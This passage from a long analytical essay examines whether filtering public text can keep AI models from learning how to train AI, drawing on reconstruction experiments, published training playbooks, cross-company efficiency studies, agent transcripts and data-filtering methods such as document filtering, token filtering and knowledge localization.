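A model might also reconstruct the deleted material from general mathematics and code. Restriction would then only add the time and computing power needed for reconstruction, and both should fall as models get better at mathematics.

Some training know-how clearly has this character. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives how the best settings should change with the length of a run. In one simplified case, the best batch size grows with the square root of that length, so a run four times as long should use batches twice as large. A model that had never read a paper on the subject might repeat the derivation if it were good enough at mathematics. But the formulas contain quantities that differ between models and datasets, which an agent would have to estimate by experiment.

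A filter can't easily remove the mathematics and code that an AI system would start from, because they have so many other uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which mainly concerns subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, describes this as an open problem. Some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction directly. They further trained three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to suppress each model's memory of one classic algorithm at a time. They then gave each model programming problems that called for the suppressed algorithm, and let it run its code and revise it after failures. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

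Without hints, all three models failed every time on 9 of the 20 algorithms. The ones they recovered were mostly simple. Depending on the model, they recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 83% to 98% of attempts, but they never recovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. Given a step-by-step explanation in words, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once. A few paragraphs in a prompt can therefore undo much of the effect of removing an idea.

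Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit, because the suppression may have left traces of the algorithm in the model. That limit applies only to the small models they tested, and a much larger model might reinvent more. Still, the result suggests that a model can be competent at programming and fail to rediscover a standard textbook idea, so restriction could meaningfully delay the rediscovery of harder ideas.

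Training know-how is harder to reconstruct than an algorithm in one respect, because it can take much longer to test. Zhao and colleagues' models could check within moments whether their code worked, whereas an agent that reinvented QK-Norm might need a full-size run to test whether it helped. Other lessons, such as the effect of extra code on SmolLM3's English scores, don't follow from any theorem, and a model without access to the results could recover them only by rerunning the experiments.

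## How much training know-how has been published

A filter can delete an experimental result only if some team has published it. Nobody has measured what share of training know-how is in public text, and measuring it directly would require the leading laboratories to list what they have withheld. But the fullest public reports show what kinds of know-how have been published. Comparisons between companies, and the time rivals take to catch up with the leaders, give a rougher idea of how much stays private.

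### Logbooks and open code

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on 992 GPUs. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was also releasing all its development notes, including a full logbook of day-to-day training.

Outsiders can learn things from such notes that the company did not set out to explain. The web page *OPT-175B*, which draws on Meta's paper and project notes, estimates that the training job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. It also points out that the logbook calls the machines' provider only "cloud", while a companion logbook refers to the same tools by names containing "azure", Microsoft's cloud service. Meta's talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered hardware failures, numerical instabilities partway through training, and the limits of applying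 results from small experiments to larger ones. All these subjects have been public since 2022, and later teams have had the same kinds of trouble.

BLOOM, another open model of the same period, came out of Hugging Face's fear, after GPT-3 appeared, that only a few companies would know how to build such models. Hugging Face launched a workshop called BigScience, in which dozens of contributors spent a year building the training software, the corpus and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for a model of about GPT-3's size.

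Much of what teams have learned since then is in open code. The core of Megatron-LM, a training framework that Moonshot used for its Kimi K2 model, has about 93,000 lines, according to Hugging Face. Teams also copy each other's designs. Qwen's first models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's. A team that copies a design inherits solutions to many problems it may never hear about. The same would be true of an agent that downloaded and ran the code.

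### Two passages from the SmolLM3 playbook

Hugging Face restarted its SmolLM3 training run after 1 trillion tokens and published the diagnosis, which would once have stayed inside the team. The engineers hadn't checked tensor parallelism, the technique that splits a model across GPUs, because their 3-billion-parameter trials had used it too and the results had looked sensible.

When they suspected the technique, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it, using the same data, architecture and settings. The version trained with it had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores. Comparing the parameters of the two runs led them to the shared random seed. After changing the seed, they repeated the comparison and trained further models to make sure nothing else was wrong. They found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores.

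Hugging Face even published the lines of code it changed. Readers learn how to isolate this kind of fault, which they could previously have learned only from a member of the team or by working it out themselves.

The other passage explains why the team gave up on calculating the best proportions of web text, code and other data automatically. Several researchers have proposed ways to do this, and Hugging Face had tried two of them, DoReMi and RHO-LOSS, in earlier projects. Both tended to give roughly the proportions in which the data already existed, and neither beat careful tuning by hand, so the team tuned SmolLM3's mixture manually.

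Negative results like this are seldom the subject of a paper. A model might well recommend these methods if its training text included the papers proposing them but no account from a team that had tried and dropped them.

The playbook also describes some of the team's mistakes. A data-processing bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation), and the team found it by chatting with the model. The team had also rushed ahead with training before many of its post-training tests were ready, and one became available only a few days before the model's release.

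Hugging Face's release post *SmolLM3* adds the exact data mixtures for all three stages of pretraining. Other open reports from 2025 and 2026 are similarly detailed. Marin described the remedies that failed as well as the one that worked, and the *K2-Horizon* team counted loss spikes in stretches of training it had discarded.

### What the open reports leave out

Even the playbook leaves things out, since Hugging Face chose to tell an organised story rather than list everything it did. A logbook written during a run is less tidy and probably shows more accurately how uncertain the engineers were.

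Most developers publish far less than this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, needed two basic facts about each model: its number of parameters and the number of tokens in its training data. A public leaderboard listed scores for more than 4,000 models but no token counts. They searched company pages and papers by hand and found total dataset sizes for 291 models. For large proprietary models, the only figures they could find were an outside website's estimates.

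The biggest training runs are the least well documented. Training SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by a standard approximation of six per parameter per token. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷, or 20,000 times as many. OpenAI's staff have talked about a few of the faults they met at that scale, but nobody has published anything like the SmolLM3 playbook for a run of that size. If some faults appear only in very large runs, any written descriptions of them are mostly in private records.

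Some training know-how is unpublished because people don't have it yet. Hugging Face admits that people don't fully understand why training becomes unstable, and that even a team that has trained a dozen models is surprised in a new way on each run. It regards training as something people learn by doing, and thinks a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

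Yet Hugging Face also thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. If that is right, open code and published recipes must now replace much of the work that once took a large team, although the two or three people would presumably need experience. For a model of a few billion parameters, public text seems to cover most of the method and a good part of the practice. It covers much less of the practice for the largest runs.

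### How efficiently different companies use compute

Mertens and colleagues asked how much of the difference in performance between models comes from the company that made them, after accounting for computing power. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses.

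They fitted this equation:

Yᵢ = β₀ + β_c log(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yᵢ | The log-odds of model i's score. If the score is y, this is ln(y / (1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50% |
| β₀ | A constant |
| β_c log(cᵢ) | The effect of training compute, where cᵢ is 6 × parameters × training tokens |
| δₜ | Shared progress: the average gain for all developers between one release period and another, at the same compute |
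| νⱼ | The company effect: how much better or worse developer j's models do than those of small developers, at the same compute and in the same period |
| εᵢ | Whatever remains, which the study treats as specific to the model |

The analysis uses three release periods of nearly equal length and separate company effects for ten major developers. It groups the smaller developers by the average compute of their models.

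Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. The researchers use this figure to convert every other effect into an equivalent amount of compute, by dividing the effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. For example, shared progress between the first and last periods adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a score from the last.

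| Comparison | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5 |
| Most efficient developer against small developers | About 61 |
| Models from the same company, 90th percentile of efficiency against 10th | 41 |
| Actual growth in compute, best model of the first period to best of the last | About 5,000 |

Mertens and colleagues' main finding is that company effects explain 14–18% of the differences in performance. They calculated the shares using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. The company share varies with the sample and reaches 34% in some groups of models from major developers. Compute explains 32% across all models and 45% among those from major developers, while shared progress explains 3–10%. The remaining 32–47% consists of differences between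 individual models.

At the frontier, compute matters far more. The paper attributes to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last, which it summarises as 80–90%. The growth in compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, but they rose by only 2.5 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by the standards of OpenAI's other models.

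Companies differ more in how much compute they need to reach a modest score. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell by a factor of 50 over the period, with company effects and shared progress contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell by a factor of about 8,000.

The compute figures for the largest closed models are estimates, but leaving those models out didn't change the overall pattern. When the analysis was repeated with a mathematics test, company effects accounted for somewhat more of the gains at the frontier. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become the leading kind. Its results may not hold for the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train them.

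### Why a company effect does not measure unwritten practice

The 14–18% includes more than know-how a filter can't reach. The study defines a company effect to include high-quality datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models (larger models whose outputs a company uses to train smaller ones) and engineering skill. A good dataset is an asset rather than a skill. Private code is written down, and a laboratory could let its own agents read it. Only part of the remainder is unwritten practice, and the regression can't separate that part out.

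Teacher models can make a company look especially skilful. The compute formula counts only the parameters and tokens of the model itself, so a small model trained on the outputs of a large one benefits from the large one's training without that compute being counted. This may be one reason why the largest company effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, at about 61 times the efficiency of small developers, rather than to the laboratories best known for training craft. The same conversion gives about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but both estimates are too imprecise to differ significantly from the figure for small developers. DeepSeek, which Hugging Face holds up as a team that learned by training often, comes out at only 2.3 times.

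The small developers are also an awkward baseline. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 leaderboard models to only 211 base models. Many entries are therefore adaptations of an existing model, and the developer named may have done no pretraining.

The company effect also can't serve as an upper limit on the value of unwritten practice. An unwritten habit that every serious laboratory shares doesn't create a difference between them. The equation gives each company a single fixed effect, so a company's improvement over time ends up in the leftover term. The data also contain only finished models. An engineer who keeps an enormous run from collapsing makes all that compute usable, but the regression attributes the result to compute. So the 80–90% at the frontier doesn't show that know-how hardly matters there.

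The 41-fold spread within companies is perhaps more informative. Models from one company draw on much the same private code and many of the same people, yet some use compute far more efficiently than others. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and uncertainty about how training will turn out may explain this. If uncertainty is a large part of the explanation, even the companies that have the practical layer can't use it to control the outcome reliably.

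### How quickly open models catch up

Another way to judge how much know-how stays private is to see how long a leader's advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

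The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, the researchers took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the leading model. They counted the two as matched if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. This standard is generous, and requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher lengthens the lag to six months.

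Public tests probably also make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. Faulty hosting may explain some of the difference, since testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside providers. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months as of October 2026.

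According to the LessWrong post, open models came closest to the leaders in January 2025, with the release of DeepSeek's R1, and the lag has grown since. But the scores from that time may have overstated how useful the open models were. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

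Part of any lag is the time it takes to train a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a rival who knew a leader's methods on the day of release would still need about three months for a new training run. On that assumption, a four-month lag leaves about one month to find out what the leader did, and the lag on private benchmarks leaves five to seven months. By either figure, an important advance would rarely stay exclusive for a year.

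That statement is about rival companies, though, and a company that releases a model's weights hasn't necessarily published how it trained the model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have their own engineers and private records. Their progress shows how fast an experienced team can match a result by any available route, and reading public text is only one of those routes.

### Staff, copied outputs and rediscovery

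People can take unwritten know-how with them when they change jobs. If this explained most of the catching up, know-how would be spreading quickly without being written down, and a filter would miss it. Epoch AI accepts that this happens, as when researchers move from OpenAI to Mistral, but doubts that it helps the companies that are behind more than the leaders. Researchers also move towards the companies with more computing power, which pay better. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody has counted the moves, and a single hire might be enough to pass on a valuable lesson.

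Rivals can also train on the outputs of a leading model, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough for distillation, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

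Epoch considers this the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute keep up, and guesses that without it they would need several times as much compute. It also expects distilled models to do worse outside the tests their makers target, and doubts that distillation can replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that trains on Claude's answers acquires some of Claude's abilities without learning how Anthropic trained Claude. To the extent that open models catch up this way, the short lag makes know-how seem to spread faster than it does.

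Differences in computing power bias the lag in the opposite direction. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company with that much more compute would probably be ahead even if its rivals knew everything it knew. Some of the four-month lag may therefore be due to compute rather than know-how, and there is no good way to tell whether this effect outweighs the help from distillation.

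In other cases, rivals more clearly worked out a method for themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch estimates that one of these, R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also suggests that seeing a breakthrough encourages rivals to put effort into reproducing it. The most useful thing a competitor learns can be that something is possible. One sentence is enough to convey that, so a filter would have trouble keeping it from a model.

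A team that knows a method works still has to find out how to make it work. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Both companies can read everything public and hire people who have worked elsewhere, yet they evidently still have a lot to learn by experiment.

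## How private and unwritten practice becomes text

Know-how that is unpublished today can still appear in a later training corpus, so Premise 3 of the argument, that the unwritten part never enters the corpus, may not stay true. Unwritten or private know-how can reach a model in at least four ways. People may write their practice down later. A model may infer it from traces in code, bug reports and discussion. A laboratory may give a model its private records. Agents that do the work leave transcripts of steps that engineers used to take without recording them.

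### Writing it down later

Published playbooks show that some teams write their practice down despite the cost. A language model could lower that cost by doing the interviewing.

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested an interviewing agent on simulated companies. The agent had to describe a data table, starting with only the names of the table and its columns. One specialist knew everything about the table. Facts about each column had spread from the specialist to other employees somewhat as an infection would, so each of them knew some of the facts or none.

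The agent had the formal hierarchy but no information about who talked to whom. It began with junior staff and moved on to anyone they recommended. After each exchange it rewrote its description, scored the new version out of ten and listed what was missing. In 864 simulations it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without speaking to the specialist.

The simulated employees were also language models, and every fact they held had started out as text. The result therefore shows that an agent can find and assemble practice that can be put into words, but it has little bearing on tacit knowledge. Real engineers are also busier and more forgetful than simulated ones, and some would rather not share what they know. Still, the method seems well suited to a lesson like the old shuffling bug at Hugging Face. The resulting notes would be a private record until the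 laboratory published them.

### Inferring practice from what experts do

Experts may be unable to explain a skill that they display whenever they use it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could work out such a skill from examples and put it into words. The skill was tutoring children in mathematics during their first five years of school.

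The study used 700 real exchanges from an earlier project, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Every exchange came with the reply a novice tutor had given and the reply an expert would have given. The earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their explanations into a three-step framework, which served as the experts' best account of their own reasoning. The training data for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the main experiment, ended about two weeks before the earlier project's paper came out, so the model could not have been trained on that project.

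Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extract the thinking process of expert teachers and write three kinds of guide. The first relied only on the model's existing knowledge, without any exchanges. The second was based on 320 exchanges and had no set format. The third was based on the same exchanges but had to have exactly three steps, like the experts' framework.

GPT-4o then used each guide to answer 122 mistakes it had not seen, and scored the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Answers written with the free-form guide from the exchanges scored highest, averaging 0.25 points more than those written with the experts' framework and 0.68 points more than the experts' own replies.

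In a second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each responded to five mistakes. Most first read one of the guides or the framework. The table gives the average gap between their scores and the experts' for usefulness and caring, so a smaller number is better.

| Guidance the novices received | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the exchanges | 0.48 |
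| GPT-4o's guide, written from the exchanges in three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written freely from the exchanges | −0.09 |

The free-form guide beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. The last figure is too imprecise to show that the novices had become as good as the experts.

On its face, this is strong evidence that a model can infer from experts' behaviour something the experts left out of their explanations. The model wrote poor and unstable guides when it saw only one to three exchanges. With more exchanges, the quality of the guides improved and then levelled off.

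But what the model recovered was fairly simple. The guide's clear advantage over the experts' framework was in caring, and the two did not differ significantly in usefulness in either study. One step in the guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices who read it opened with something like "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but as one option in a list of ten. Any tutor could have stated this habit if asked, so it looks more like the experts failed to say what matters most than that they had knowledge they couldn't put into words.

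Another weakness is that a language model did nearly all the scoring. Eight experienced tutors checked 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The guides from a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did no better than having no guide, and the three-step version did worse.

The nearest equivalent in model training would be a few hundred faults, each with a beginner's response beside an expert's. Public logs such as Meta's logbook and Marin's retrospective don't offer this, because each records what one team did on one run, with nobody else's decision to compare. A leading laboratory has records of far more runs and could assemble something closer to the tutoring data.

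### Conventions that coding agents miss

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for inference from traces. The researchers tested coding agents on 25 real software projects in fields that include reinforcement learning and model optimisation. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19.1% of the tasks, even though it could read every file in the project. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution relied on raised its success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code improved the rate by only 4.8% in relative terms.

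In one failure, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document search engine. The project wraps each user's query in a template before turning it into numbers for comparison, so the stored passages need the same template, but no file documents this. The agent left the template out. It also didn't register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program would look for it, so those parts would have silently used a default model. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test. Its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap, and it never looked for either convention.

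SmolLM3's shared random seed was also a silent fault, because training ran normally but produced a worse model. Silent faults make it harder to undo a corpus restriction with a search engine, because an agent has no reason to search for a remedy unless it notices a problem, such as a loss spike.

Jiang and colleagues then let the agent practise. They removed the bodies of existing functions, had the agent rewrite them, and ran the same inputs through both versions. When the outputs differed, the agent revised its code for up to three rounds. It then wrote down what it had learned. The PRAXIS software attached each lesson to the relevant part of the project and showed it whenever the agent later opened that part. The success rate rose to 32.06%.

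Their results don't fully support their conclusion that direct analysis of source code can't recover this kind of knowledge. When they skipped the practice and drew the lessons straight from the code, with the rest of the software in place, the agent completed 27.48% of the tasks, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't need practice. The gain was also uneven. On the reinforcement-learning projects, which are closest to training work, success rose only from 18.87% to 22.64%. With GPT-5.5 in place of DeepSeek-V3.2, the overall rate rose from 16.03% to 42.75%.

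The tutoring study and PRAXIS conflict less than they seem to. In both, the model could compare good work with poor work. GPT-4o had experts' and novices' replies to the same mistakes, and the practising agent had its own code and a working version. The coding agent that only read the project had no such comparison. If that explains the difference in results, finished code alone will be a poor source of unwritten practice, and a history of attempts and corrections will be a much better one.

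A model with access to a training codebase could practise in the same way, by comparing its attempts with the working functions. This method would not work for a full-size training run, because nobody has a correct version to check each decision against.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna

In July 2026 OpenAI released a family of models that included Sol, its flagship at the time, and Luna, a smaller and cheaper one. The company said Sol had post-trained Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researcher asked Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the presentation that a team of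 senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

Described that way, the case seems to directly refute the second conclusion, that models lack the practical knowledge that matters. A model was apparently given a few lines of instruction and supplied the rest of the know-how itself.

Two days after the release, Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, gave a narrower account. He said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job, but did not invent a training recipe. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, and he still considered that a huge deal.

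It is also unclear whether this run produced the Luna that customers use. In an exchange reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Nikola Jurkovic asked OpenAI to confirm his understanding that Sol had taken a configuration, made small changes to a file that schedules runs, and started a run in a controlled environment, separately from Luna's actual post-training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had come nowhere near rebuilding the company's infrastructure, but had done much more than press a button, and that the task had previously needed skilled employees. He didn't say whether the run was part of Luna's actual post-training. thezvi judged the feat impressive but overstated, which seems right.

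The prompt could be short because OpenAI's files already contained much of the information Sol needed. Somebody had chosen the values in that configuration, presumably after trial and error like that in the SmolLM3 run, and Sol could reuse them without any information about why they were chosen. A model that can open a laboratory's files can thus benefit from its practical know-how without having learned it in training, and filtering public text would not remove those files.

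The case is weaker evidence about judgement. None of these accounts describes a fault that Sol had to diagnose or a run that it decided to abandon. They also don't show how Sol would have managed without a configuration from a closely related model. A customer who gives Sol the same prompt can't expect the same result, because they don't have OpenAI's files.

The case also can't show how much Sol's ordinary training text helped. A model trained without machine-learning text might have adapted the configuration just as well, or it might have failed to identify which values to change for a smaller model.

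### Whether laboratories train on their own records

Sol read OpenAI's files while it worked. A laboratory could also train a model on such files, so that the model would have the knowledge wherever it ran.

OpenAI's public description of its training data doesn't mention internal code, run logs, staff messages or transcripts of agents, which leaves open whether OpenAI trains on them. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for the versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI released in August, lists public internet data, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". "Researchers" could mean people whom OpenAI pays to write examples, or it could include its own engineers doing their ordinary work.

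Training a model on a company's own repositories would probably make it more useful to the company's engineers, who would no longer need to explain the same conventions in every session. But if the company released that model, a customer might extract trade secrets from it. The company could avoid this by training a separate version for internal use, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

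The word "users" in OpenAI's list may matter as much. Engineers at other companies use these agents for training work and may paste in configurations, logs and error messages. If those sessions enter OpenAI's training data, their employers' unpublished practice could reach a model through OpenAI's product. How often this happens would depend on contracts and users' privacy settings.

### Transcripts of agents' work

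An engineer who glances at a loss curve and decides to leave the run alone usually records nothing. An agent doing the same job has to retrieve the curve, and its transcript shows what it looked at, what it tried and what the results were. Handing work to agents therefore produces text about steps that previously went unrecorded.

Agents now do much of the programming at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026), so most of the rise had probably happened by then. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that engineers were shipping eight times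 as much code per quarter as in 2024.

These figures cover all kinds of code, from training software to web pages, and don't show who decides what to train or when to restart. They do imply that many records of working sessions exist, or existed until someone deleted them. When a person writes code by hand, the repository keeps the finished version and a short note, while an agent's session can also include failed versions and the engineer's corrections. For example, an engineer who would have avoided a faulty machine without mentioning it now has to tell the agent to avoid it.

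OpenAI reports a similar change in its July launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The company says its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in six months. Its researchers use Sol to diagnose failures, optimise training systems, run experiments and interpret results, activities where much unwritten practice lies. The company cautions that such measures of use don't by themselves measure research progress.

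Companies can study these sessions in bulk. For a report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, using methods meant to protect their privacy. The report isn't evidence that Anthropic trains on the sessions.

PRAXIS offers some evidence on whether transcripts contain usable practice. When Jiang and colleagues let their agent keep extracting lessons from its own work during the test, it improved in most of the fields they covered. But SWE-Exp, another method of learning from past sessions, completed only 7.83% of the tasks in the same comparison, while an ordinary agent completed 19.08%. Jiang and colleagues blame the lack of any check on the quality of the lessons, many of which were too general to help. A laboratory with millions of transcripts would still have to work out which decisions in them were good, and in model training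 that may not be clear for weeks.

Transcripts also leave out what people decide before they involve an agent. If a senior engineer reads a curve and types "let it run", the transcript records the decision but not what the engineer saw in the curve that led to it. A model might still learn the skill from enough such decisions paired with the curves and outcomes, much as GPT-4o learned from tutors' replies. None of these studies has shown this for model training.

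### What a filter misses and what a developer can still withhold

Premise 3 fails in different ways on the four routes. A filter on public text misses most of the text these routes produce, but the laboratory that holds this text could often keep it from a model by other means.

| Route | Does a filter on public text catch it? | What could the laboratory withhold? |
|---|---|---|
| People write it down later | Only what they publish, and only for models trained afterwards | Notes it has not published |
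| A model infers it from traces | Only if the filter removes code and bug reports as well as explanations | Its own repositories, but not open ones |
| A laboratory supplies private records | No | Nearly all of them, both in training and at run time |
| Agents produce transcripts | No, unless somebody publishes them | Past transcripts, though an agent sees its current session |

The second route is the hardest to close. A filter aimed at papers and forum posts would miss the code of open-source training frameworks, and a model could infer some conventions from that code. Removing the code as well would take away much of the model's general programming ability.

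Private records are easier to control, but a developer loses more by withholding them. A laboratory that kept its configurations away from its agents would lose help that, by Liu's estimate, saved two researchers two weeks on one job. Competitors that allowed access would move faster. If a developer filtered machine-learning papers out of the corpus but then opened its training repository to the finished model, it would accept the drawbacks of the restriction and lose much of the benefit.

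A laboratory keeps more control over its private records if a model only reads them while it works than if the model is trained on them. Without training, the laboratory can revoke the model's access, and a thief who copies the model's parameters doesn't get the records. After training, the thief also gets whatever the model learned from the records, and the laboratory can't easily remove that knowledge from the model.

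## What filtering removes from a model

A filter can directly reach the part of training know-how that is in public text. Researchers have tested what a model loses when its developer withholds a subject, usually biology or medicine. The three main methods differ in how they would treat, for example, a long Python tutorial with one paragraph on stopping loss spikes in a neural network. Document filtering either drops or keeps the whole tutorial. Token filtering keeps the tutorial but stops the model from learning that paragraph. Knowledge localization trains on everything but steers what the model learns from the paragraph into a set of parameters that the developer later sets to zero.

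### Deleting whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest public test of document filtering. The researchers wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for dangerous material, they used published, fairly harmless biology that such a person would need as background.

Their filter had up to two stages. The first searched each document for specialist terms and kept those with fewer than two, about nine in ten. A classifier then scored the rest and discarded those it rated as likely to be on the unwanted subject. The classifier was a small language model trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, and running it took less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

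The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. For the web text, it skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list had flagged, 8.42% of the total. It then topped up the filtered data to the original size, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained for equally long and differed only in their training data.

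The standard test of hazardous biology knowledge, WMDP-Bio, offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also measured the probability a model assigned to each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they also did worse than the unfiltered model, but their scores didn't fall as close to chance. They showed little or no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

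A fairly crude filter can therefore leave a model ignorant of a specialist subject, at least at this size.

### Hiding single tokens

A document filter can remove a stray sentence only by removing the whole document, and a model can learn a good deal from such sentences. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations scattered through English web pages. Their method therefore filters individual tokens rather than whole documents.

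To label individual tokens, the researchers ran sample documents through an existing language model and examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into components people can describe. They picked out the components that respond to medical content and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens could qualify on weaker evidence, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". The researchers then used these labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute, and ran it over the whole corpus.

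They tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford filtered training text to keep medical knowledge out of their models while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, measured how well the filtered models predicted medical text, and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, this was about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about one thirtieth with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size because filtering reduced how much larger models gained at medicine from their extra compute.

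The trend is more reliable than the exact figure of 7,000. If training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. So the figure of 7,000 apparently comes from extending the unfiltered models' curve below the smallest model in the series.

The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. They used medical words when answering open questions, but nearly always wrongly; for example, one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

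The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few passages a filter misses, in which case filtering would become less effective again at some larger size. Today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

### Steering a subject into removable parameters

Both kinds of filter depend on labels, and labeling a whole corpus is practical only if each label takes little work or computation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that such labels can be inaccurate. O'Brien and colleagues' filter could catch 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was on the subject. A more selective filter would delete less of the harmless text but miss more of the unwanted text.

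Shilov and colleagues' method, a form of knowledge localization, tolerates some missed text. Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. They then handle each piece of text according to its label:

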